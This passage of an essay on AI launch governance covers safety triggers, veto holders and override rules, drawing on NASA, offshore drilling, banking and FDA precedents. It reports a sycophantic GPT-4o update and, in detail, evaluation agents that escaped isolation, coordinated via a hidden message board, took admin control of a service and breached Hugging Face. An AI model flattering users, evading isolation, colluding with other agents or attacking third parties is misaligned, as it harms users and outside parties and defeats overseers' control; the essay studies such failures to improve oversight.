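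The 0.1% standard itself shouldn't carry over to launches. It deliberately makes stopping a trial difficult, because a trial that ends early may never produce a reliable answer. Monitoring boards often accept weaker evidence when they stop a trial for harm. A safety hold is also temporary, which is another reason to require less evidence.

### How strict a trigger should be

A stricter trigger stops more unsafe launches and also more safe ones. To see how this trades off, imagine a company with 20 launches, 2 of which are unsafe. Under an ordinary test rule, the company holds a launch if the model fails a test that catches 80% of unsafe launches and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it also holds launches when the results are unclear, which catches 95% of the unsafe launches but wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. On average, the results would be:

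| | Ordinary test rule | "Cannot rule out" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe launches held | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Unsafe launches missed | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Safe launches held needlessly | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Total holds | 3.4 | 7.3 |

The stricter rule prevents 0.3 more unsafe launches but causes 3.6 more needless holds, or 12 needless holds for each unsafe launch prevented. It is the better rule if a missed unsafe launch does more harm than 12 needless holds. If a needless hold lasts two weeks, 12 of them add up to about half a year of delay. That is a small harm compared with releasing a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but the ordinary rule is probably better for a model that is only sometimes rude.

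The break-even point depends heavily on how many launches are unsafe. If one launch in 20 is unsafe, it rises to about 25 needless holds, and if four in 20 are unsafe, it falls to about 5. Nobody knows the true share for frontier models, or the error rates of most safety tests. The company also pays for every needless hold, while much of the harm from an unsafe launch falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose too lax a rule.

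A strict rule causes less delay when reviewers decide quickly. If they could clear a needless hold in three days instead of two weeks, 12 needless holds would add up to 36 days of delay. Under either rule in the example, more than half of the holds are needless, so a run of false alarms doesn't by itself mean that a company set its trigger badly.

### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on favourable test results to launch an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, even though some testers were uneasy about the update. It made the model sycophantic, which meant that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

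OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision to launch the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems but had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

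The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about a day.

The user trial was weak evidence because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable, so the training and the trial were both biased toward what users enjoyed. The testers were one of the few checks without that bias, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the trial results because the doubts were subjective.

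Before the rollback, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception, but mainly to track progress. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good, and it began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process.

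This is an improvement, but the new trigger is discretionary. The post doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, or what happens when testers are uneasy but managers aren't. Under the sample objection clause, one written doubt would have delayed the update by up to five working days while reviewers prepared an answer. They might not have found the sycophancy in that time, but the delay would have done OpenAI little harm, because it began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

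OpenAI also expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. Triggers that apply only to new models wouldn't cover an update like this one.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

The people who decided to launch GPT-4o knew about the doubts, but before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, the warnings didn't reach everyone who needed them. The agents involved, AI models working through long tasks on their own, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

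The table draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also reports the July pause and the approval to restart. Two of the three investigators work at METR, and the third, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
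|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required" |
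| 5 July | A shared internal service had crashed the night before, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused a number of evaluations |
| 5–6 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant | Fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw |
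| 7 July | The same | OpenAI approved a restart |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not yet detected the attack on Hugging Face | Evaluations continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

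Staff had noticed the message board in May and again on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders of the incident response still didn't know it existed. They had repaired the service that crashed, so the restart on 7 July was a reasonable response to the crash. But they didn't know about the more important problem, which was that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been working together.

OpenAI's two accounts, both dated 26 August, differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. In the technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It changes "could" to "should" in the blog post summarising the report. Outsiders have little evidence to check either version against. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI ran its investigation, and nearly all the agent records they read date from 7 July or later. They attribute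 the approval to restart to "OpenAI", without naming a person or committee.

Not For Private Gain argues that these details "strongly suggest" that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. It does seem to have been avoidable. Under the sample incident clause, forbidden internet access would have stopped the work in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, and the alert of 27 June would have stopped it again, two weeks before the attack. Whether the breach was foreseeable is harder to judge, because the people who could have foreseen it had only parts of the evidence. That is still a failure of the company, but clearer escalation would have helped more than better judgment on the day.

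The restart also lacked a good release condition. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws, but apparently no one had to collect earlier reports about the same service, which would have turned up the observations from May. The restart was also very large. According to Wijk and colleagues, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The first unauthorised messages appeared within about 20 hours. A smaller, closely watched restart might have exposed the problem before the agents reached anyone else's systems, although the message board might not have formed with fewer agents.

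A trigger for every kind of misbehaviour would be unworkable, since OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a common problem in training and evaluations. Getting around an access limit is a narrower trigger. OpenAI's planned escalation triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. The observations from May would have met at least one of these. OpenAI also promises that the plan will settle who can pause work and who can approve restarting it. It was still developing the plan when the report came out.

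### Making the company show that it is safe to continue

With most of these triggers, work goes ahead unless somebody finds a problem. In late September 2026, after pausing training of its latest models, OpenAI proposed the reverse for reinforcement learning on frontier models, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company would have to submit a safety case before starting this stage. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. The executives responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

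Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used these structured arguments long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them in decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy one.

A safety case matters most when evidence is missing. A company that hasn't tested for a danger can continue under a threshold rule, because it has no result that would stop it, but under a safety-case rule it must first fill the gap in its argument. The safety-case rule therefore extends the missing-evaluation trigger to dangers that aren't on any list of required tests, if the reviewers think of them. It would also produce more needless holds, as the "cannot rule out" rule did in the worked example.

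thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice. The doubt is reasonable. The company writes the argument and its own executives approve it, so the case may leave out whatever nobody inside has noticed. A safety case for the July evaluations would probably have relied on the test environment, which OpenAI had "tested and validated" before the agents found unknown flaws in it. The reviewers might well have approved it.

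A safety case would have been more useful after the approval, if OpenAI had tied it to what staff saw next:

The safety case lists the claims it depends on. If anyone observes something that contradicts one of those claims, the run stops until the company revises the case and the reviewers approve it again. The reviewers meet within three days.

One of the safety case's claims would have been that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The team that saw them reach it in May would have needed to know only that this contradicted the safety case, not why it mattered.

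## Deciding who holds the veto

Under the sample triggers, a "veto holder" makes the hardest judgments, deciding whether a repair is good enough or a hold should continue. A company can give that job to one named officer, an internal committee, a board committee, any employee, or an outside evaluator working inside the company.

Any choice of veto holder has to pass four tests. The holder must learn what the people closest to the model know. Nobody who wants the launch should control the holder's pay, job or budget. The holder needs enough time and staff to check the evidence. The rules must specify whether the launch goes ahead if the holder hasn't answered by launch day. NASA's safety staff did badly on all four tests before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

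### How NASA's safety staff fell silent

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

Schedule pressure was part of the problem. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the date for launching a section of the International Space Station, to prove to the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in under 16 months. In the shuttle and station managers' monthly briefings to NASA's chief, more than half the slides typically concerned the days of slack left before that launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down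 to it. Several senior managers told investigators there was no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the evidence supported the workforce.

There had also been an earlier warning about the foam. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. NASA had classified every earlier known loss of foam from that area as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time the programme's managers recorded only an "action", which assigned a task to the team responsible for the tank. The task was due after the next launch, and the deadline then slipped past Columbia's launch too. A trigger is of little use if the people whose launch it would delay can decide that an event doesn't count.

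Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia but were "largely silent", and the accident investigation board blamed the whole organisation for that silence. The shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, and its budget affected how much oversight it could "buy". The programme manager had a safety staff of one. Another official advised the programme on safety and also ran the review meant to let headquarters check the programme's safety work, so he was assessing himself. Safety staff who did object had to out-argue people who almost always had more information.

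Their silence mattered because managers treated the flight as safe unless somebody showed otherwise. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the evidence most likely to show it.

### The technical authority that NASA built

The Board recommended moving several powers from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority, which would own the safety requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte's summary: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

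Waivers had become routine at NASA. The agency listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

The Board also considered a 2002 task force's idea of requiring three "keys" to certify a flight, held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body. If any of the three did not respond, the launch could not go ahead. The Board thought the idea was imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to shut down flight preparations.

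NASA first created an authority made up of designated people across the agency. After the first flight following the accident, a new administrator moved the role into NASA's existing engineering organisations. A review group judged that NASA had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. But three months before the next planned launch, NASA was again under dangerous pressure to fly, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. It had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before finishing the tank's safety tests.

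NASA's current system has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. According to its governance handbook (NASA, 2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from the programmes they oversee. In a 2018 review, a senior council ordered no change to this funding, according to a decision memo (NASA, 2018). Separate funding fixes the worst of the problem created when programmes pay the people who oversee them.

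The technical authorities have narrower powers than the Board proposed. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, they approve waivers to the requirements they are responsible for, while the programme manager stays responsible for safety. A launch that needs a waiver therefore needs a technical authority's agreement, but the handbook gives approval of launch readiness to the heads of the mission directorates, who also manage budgets and schedules. An engineer worried about something no requirement covers has to file a formal dissent, which the technical authorities guide through the hierarchy, as *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains. In a dispute between a programme and a technical authority, NASA's associate administrator oversees both sides.

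The shuttle flew too few missions after the reform to show whether it worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, after losing two in the first 113 flights. At that earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even without the reform.

An AI company can copy the separate funding fairly easily. It should also copy the power the Board wanted over anomalies, because the same problem arises when its staff decide whether an agent's behaviour is an incident or an ordinary bug. Waivers are a poorer model for AI, since NASA had built up detailed engineering requirements over decades and an AI company has far fewer requirements to waive.

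### Anyone can stop work offshore, but one person restarts it

In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) later added two powers to the safety programmes that US offshore operators must run: *stop-work authority*, which everyone has, and *ultimate work authority*, which only one person has at a time.

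A US federal regulation, available in full in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives all personnel the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job then makes sure the work stops in an orderly way.

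Restarting is harder, because work can resume only when the person with ultimate work authority determines that there is no imminent danger or that it has passed. The operator must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone on site must always know who holds the authority, including when it passes to somebody else. If several rigs or platforms work together, one person must hold it for the whole operation.

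The split makes sense because a worker may see that something is wrong without knowing the cause, which is enough to justify a pause but not to judge whether a repair will work. It also limits the damage from a false alarm, because the person with ultimate authority can end the stoppage quickly. Under a rule like this, a named person would have had to determine that the danger had passed and put the decision in writing before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July 2026.

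Two features of the rule don't suit AI companies. First, its threshold is "imminent" danger, which fits a gas leak. A model that could help somebody make a weapon might not cause harm until months after its release, so an AI company needs a threshold based on severity instead. Second, the operator chooses who holds ultimate work authority, and these provisions don't require that person to be independent of the operator's schedule. An AI company that copied the rule literally could give its head of product the power to lift holds.

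### Why workers who can stop work often don't

A right to stop work doesn't help if people are afraid to use it. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the rig's owner, Transocean, commissioned a survey of its employees. The presidential commission on the disaster reported that 46% of the rig's crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The question was about other people's fear of reporting, so it doesn't measure how often workers failed to stop a job. But stopping a job is more conspicuous and more expensive than reporting a problem, so it probably takes more courage.

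NASA had a similar gap between policy and practice. It told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the Board found that this did not reflect reality. Colleagues sometimes disregarded safety "time outs". Some engineers who were worried about Columbia's tyres simulated the landing after hours instead of raising the matter through official channels. Others emailed colleagues about their fears, but the messages never reached the mission's managers.

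Fear of punishment was only one deterrent to speaking up. NASA praised staff for every day they saved, and the Board found that nobody wanted to be the one to say that the agency couldn't make the date. In meetings, people felt pressure to stay quiet about anything outside their own speciality. An AI engineer who notices something odd in a biology test may hesitate for the same reason, even at a company that would never punish her. A framework can help by letting people start a hold privately instead of in front of colleagues who have worked on the launch for months.

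These findings come from accidents, so they overrepresent the places where people stayed silent. They are still a good reason not to rely on employees alone.

### What a bank must settle before its risk chief gets a veto

Banks have a head of risk, a senior officer who checks whether loans and investments are too dangerous. The internal governance guidelines of the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, don't require banks to give this officer a veto. Under the guidelines, a bank that wants to give one over decisions made below its management body, such as approving a large loan, should specify the scope of the veto, the procedure for escalation or appeal, and how the management body will be involved.

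EU banking law also protects the officer. A bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory role, and the pay of staff in control functions must not depend on the results of the business they check. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive's side appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms.

The bank's veto covers only decisions made below the management body. That works for loans, since lending staff make most of those decisions. Companies decide to launch frontier models far less often, and the chief executive often makes the decision personally. A veto that bound everyone except the chief executive might never apply to a major launch. An AI company that copies the guidelines should therefore first check that the veto covers the person who actually approves releases.

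### The five designs compared

The table applies the four tests to each design in its usual form.

| Veto holder | Information | Independence | Time and staff | If the holder is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer | Good, if staff can report directly | Depends on who sets the officer's pay and can dismiss them | Full-time, but needs analysts and a deputy | Can block the launch, since one answer is plainly missing |
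| Internal committee | Good across departments | Weak if members work for people who want the launch | Members usually have other jobs | Launch goes ahead unless the rules require a vote |
| Board committee | Mostly second-hand, through management | Stronger, if members have no stake in the company's profits | Part-time, often without analysts | Launch goes ahead unless the rules require approval |
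| Any employee | First-hand but partial | Weak, since the company controls their career | No time set aside | Launch goes ahead |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Depends on the access the company allows | Weak if the company chooses and pays the evaluator | Few organisations have enough experts | Depends on the contract |

Giving the veto to a single officer is the clearest choice. Staff know whom to call, the officer can answer within hours, and nobody can blame a group for the decision. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has a director who serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most schedule disputes. When the Board examined the programme, it had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, though its training and engineering probably contributed as much as its director's tenure. The weakness is that the company depends on one person's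 judgment, and the veto offers little protection if that person is too timid to use it.

A committee can correct one member's mistake and combine knowledge of biology, hacking and the product, but it can also dilute a warning. During Columbia's flight, engineers gave one group a 40-minute briefing on the foam damage, and the managers' team above it received a three-minute version. The person leading the managers' meeting was in a hurry to conclude that the flight was safe. A committee that needs a majority to stop a launch would probably have let that conclusion stand. If one member could start a hold and only a majority could lift it, the doubters would not have needed to persuade the others first.

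Of the five, only a board committee has a natural claim to authority over the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power on paper. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a trust that can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Neither power establishes who decides on a launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate for such decisions to go to the board.

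The power to appoint directors or dismiss the chief executive is a poor substitute for the power to hold one model. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after staff and investors revolted, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety concerns, so it didn't test a safety veto. It did show that when a board uses its most drastic power, the decision can be reversed and directors can lose their seats. A two-week hold on a single release gives staff and investors much less reason to revolt.

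None of the five designs is good enough alone. Employees have the best information but the least protection, and the reverse is true of board members. In the most promising arrangement, many people can start a hold, one protected officer decides when it ends, and a board committee oversees the officer but has to review only the disputed cases.

### Whether a veto makes refusal too easy

Managers can fairly object that refusing is the safest career move for an officer with an independent veto if that officer takes the blame for a disaster but loses nothing when a good product is late. The Board's proposal for NASA is open to this criticism because it would have given the technical authority no responsibility for schedule or cost.

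The counterargument is that an advisory role biases decisions toward launching, because the people who decide gain from the launch and bear little of the harm if it goes badly.

Suppose an unsafe launch does as much harm as 50 needless holds. Someone who gave full weight to both harms would hold any model with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. An executive who feels all the harm of delay but only a tenth of the harm of an unsafe launch would launch any model with less than about a 17% chance. An officer who feels all the harm of an unsafe launch but only a tenth of the harm of delay would hold any model above 0.2%.

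Both would make mistakes, but the executive's would be worse. If a needless hold does one unit of harm, launching a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe does an expected 5 units and holding it does 0.9, yet the executive launches it. For a model with a 1% chance, holding does about 1 unit and launching does 0.5, yet the officer holds it. The executive's mistake adds about eight times as much expected harm as the officer's. These numbers are invented, and the officer's mistake would be the larger one for a product whose failures do less harm than a delay. The objection is therefore a good reason to exclude minor launches from the veto, but a weak reason to give up the veto for dangerous ones.

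A company can also discourage needless holds without tying the officer's pay to sales. It can require every hold to have written reasons, a deadline and a condition for lifting it. The board committee can then review needless holds as well as missed dangers, and ask whether the officer could have cleared the needless ones faster. The Navy's reactor programme goes further by making its technical authority responsible for safety itself, so the people who can refuse must also find a safe way to proceed.

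### What embedded evaluators can stop

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic committed to doing so on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

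As Rubio-Licht describes it, the pledge lets evaluators inspect and report, but not stop a launch. This matches the industry's usual view of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a complement to the developer's own, and leaves the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Access is still useful, because an embedded evaluator could have read the alerts about OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face and might have asked why the test continued. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Rubio-Licht adds that evaluators need leverage, such as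 a rule that a model that fails must be changed or stay unreleased. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, but access alone would not let them block a release.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research centre, illustrates what a serious outside check requires. It reviews US Air Force rockets from the first design requirements to the countdown, then sends the Air Force a formal letter verifying that each rocket is ready. A missing letter is easy to notice, so a lack of objection isn't mistaken for approval. When the Board examined the corporation in 2003, it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and was under no cost or schedule pressure. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The Board credited the corporation's reviews with significantly reducing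 engineering errors, though the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways.

AI has no outside body on that scale. A commentary in Fortune (2026) in favour of the FRONTIER Act concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models. These developers would have enough experts, but they would also profit from delaying a rival, which would bias them more than simply having nothing to lose from a veto.

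When a company pays its own evaluators, it creates the problem that NASA had when its programmes bought their own safety services. An evaluator who wants a contract renewed has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. A pooled fund could pay several evaluators for fixed terms that the company could not end early over an unwelcome finding.

Companies needn't wait for a law to give evaluators some power. If evaluators have employee-like access, a company can also give them an employee's right to start a hold. They would not need the staff to certify the whole model, only enough access to notice a serious problem and explain it. The following clause gives them that right and keeps the decision to resume with somebody else:

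> Any employee, contractor or embedded evaluator who believes that a model could cause severe harm, or that a required safeguard has failed, may start a hold by telling the safety officer in writing. They need not prove the danger or know its cause. The model does not move to its next stage while the hold lasts. The company may not punish anyone for starting a hold in good faith, or end an evaluator's contract or access because of it. Only the safety officer may lift a hold, unless the officer started it, in which case the board's safety committee decides. The committee appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay and budget, and must approve any dismissal. The officer's pay does not depend on launches or revenue. The officer decides within five working days and records the concern, the evidence and the reasons. If the officer extends the hold, the record also states what the company must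 show to end it and the next review date. If the officer is unavailable, a deputy the committee named in advance decides. The hold continues until one of them decides.

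## Writing the override procedure

Once a safety officer has extended a hold, the people who want the launch can meet the release condition, wait, or ask someone more senior to override the hold. If the framework has no rule for overrides, the chief executive may keep asking the officer to reconsider until the answer changes, or a manager may decide that the review never applied to this launch. Either way, no one has to admit to overruling a safety objection.

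Writing the procedure down could make overrides look normal, and a company may fill out an override form more readily than it would break its own rules. It can limit this risk by prohibiting overrides for some triggers, such as a required test that nobody has run. For other triggers, a signed override seems much better than one that nobody can trace.

### The parts of an override rule

1. Who may override. The rule names one person or body, who can't delegate the power. The board's safety committee is the best choice because it doesn't run the launch. If the chief executive has the power instead, the committee should be able to reverse the decision before the model goes out.
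2. On what grounds. Two are defensible. One is evidence that the danger is smaller than the veto holder believed. The other is serious harm from the delay itself, for example if hospitals are under a cyberattack that the model could help them stop. A launch date, lost revenue or a rival's release is not a ground.
3. With what written reasons. Before the launch, the person overriding signs a statement of the evidence on both sides, the harm that could follow, and why the company should accept that risk.
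4. Who learns of it, and when. The veto holder, the board committee and whoever raised the concern receive the statement at least 24 hours before the launch, while they can still act on it.
5. How objectors record their dissent. They write it themselves, and the company attaches it unedited.
6. When the override lapses. It covers one version of one model at one stage, until a fixed date. The hold then returns unless the company has met the release condition.

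### How Challenger's engineers were overruled

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made Challenger's boosters, advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch below 53°F. That was the seal temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked past the seals. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reconstructed the call in its 1986 report. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another manager, George Hardy, said that the advice appalled him but that he would not launch against it, so Thiokol had a veto in practice.

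Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Two engineers argued their case again. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without any new test or measurement.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove to NASA that the booster would fail, and couldn't. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers, testified that this reversed the usual practice, in which a contractor had to show that it was safe to fly.

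Mulloy considered the temperature data inconclusive because the seals had also leaked on a warm flight. But the people on the call had mostly compared flights on which the seals were damaged. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found a clear pattern. Seals had heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If Mulloy or Lund had needed to set out the evidence on both sides before going ahead, one of them might have made the same comparison.

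Thiokol did put its new advice in writing, in a one-page fax to NASA that called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. The fax presented this as an engineering assessment and didn't mention that the engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. The Commission found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval didn't know about the original recommendation or that the engineers still opposed launching. They also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a launch constraint concerning the seals for six flights in a row.

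The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers broke no NASA rule the night before the launch. If she was right, NASA needed to change its rules more than its managers.

Thiokol withdrew its own objection, so on paper there was no override. An override rule that applies only while the veto holder still objects would not have applied. So if a veto holder drops an objection under pressure and without new evidence, the company should have to complete the same record as for an override.

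### NASA's present rules on dissent and waivers

Under NASA's requirements for managing space flight projects, anyone in an unresolved dispute can now agree with the decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write and sign a document with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager's written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. In urgent cases, the parties can present their arguments orally first and write them up afterwards.

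The notice to managers two levels up would have helped most in 1986, when one layer of managers kept the dispute to itself. The joint statement of facts is also worth copying, because it lets a busy board member see where the two sides disagree. An AI company should add a requirement that the launch wait until a manager has ruled on the dissent.

A NASA waiver needs a technical authority's agreement. If it puts people at risk, those people or their official spokesperson must also formally consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. The consent rule is harder for an AI company to copy, because it can't ask everyone a model might harm the way NASA can ask its astronauts. That is a good reason to give the override to directors who must put the public's safety ahead of shareholders.

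### A drug approval published with its objections

In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen over its reviewers' objections, and then released the memos in which its officials had argued about the drug. Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles and kills most of them as young adults. Their bodies make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle.

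The evidence was thin. The main trial, run by the drug's maker, Sarepta, had 12 patients. In a separate group of boys, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks of treatment. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a laboratory result is "reasonably likely" to predict a drug's benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a trial to confirm that benefit. The dispute was over whether such a small rise in dystrophin met the "reasonably likely" standard.

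Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought it did. She argued that the law allowed flexibility for rare, fatal diseases and that even small amounts of dystrophin might help. Ellis Unger, who led the office responsible for the review, called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo" and appealed. The FDA's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, led a board that examined the dispute. She shared Unger's doubts about the evidence and was troubled by how early Woodcock had become involved. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock and let the approval stand.

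Anyone can read in the memos who made the decision, on what grounds, and what the dissenters thought. The memos also record Woodcock's warning, which the company might not have wanted in print, that without approval Sarepta might lack the money to keep studying this drug and others like it. The sample rule above would not allow an override on that ground, and the public could judge how much her warning influenced the decision only because the FDA released the memos.

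Later evidence has not settled the dispute. The European Medicines Agency refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018, partly because the main trial had compared it with a placebo for only 24 weeks and found no meaningful difference in how far the boys could walk. In some later studies, treated boys declined more slowly than untreated boys from other datasets, but the groups may have differed in other ways. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a confirmatory trial of two closely related drugs had missed its main goal. That result counts somewhat against eteplirsen, though the trial didn't test it.

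The FDA had required a confirmatory trial of eteplirsen itself, with a report due in May 2021. The trial was far from finished by then, but the drug stayed on sale. The approval set a deadline for evidence but no automatic consequence for missing it. There was a humane reason not to set one, because withdrawing the drug would have taken away a treatment some families believed in. An AI company has much less reason to leave an override open-ended, because it can usually switch its users back to an older model.

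### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

The FDA's reviewers lost an argument that everyone could see. At OpenAI, the allegations are that people went around the reviewers altogether.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. Models above agreed capability thresholds went to the board "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft said they had used this process for GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model.

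A New Yorker investigation in April 2026, summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), gave a different account. In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a meeting of its board at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

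That confirmation covers only which model Microsoft tested, not whether it skipped the review. According to the account, OpenAI advised against the test, yet its leadership didn't know about it. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who never told the executives. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the board could also be true if the review came after the test. The company might also have argued that a limited test isn't a "first release". A framework can rule out that argument by counting any use by members of the public as a release.

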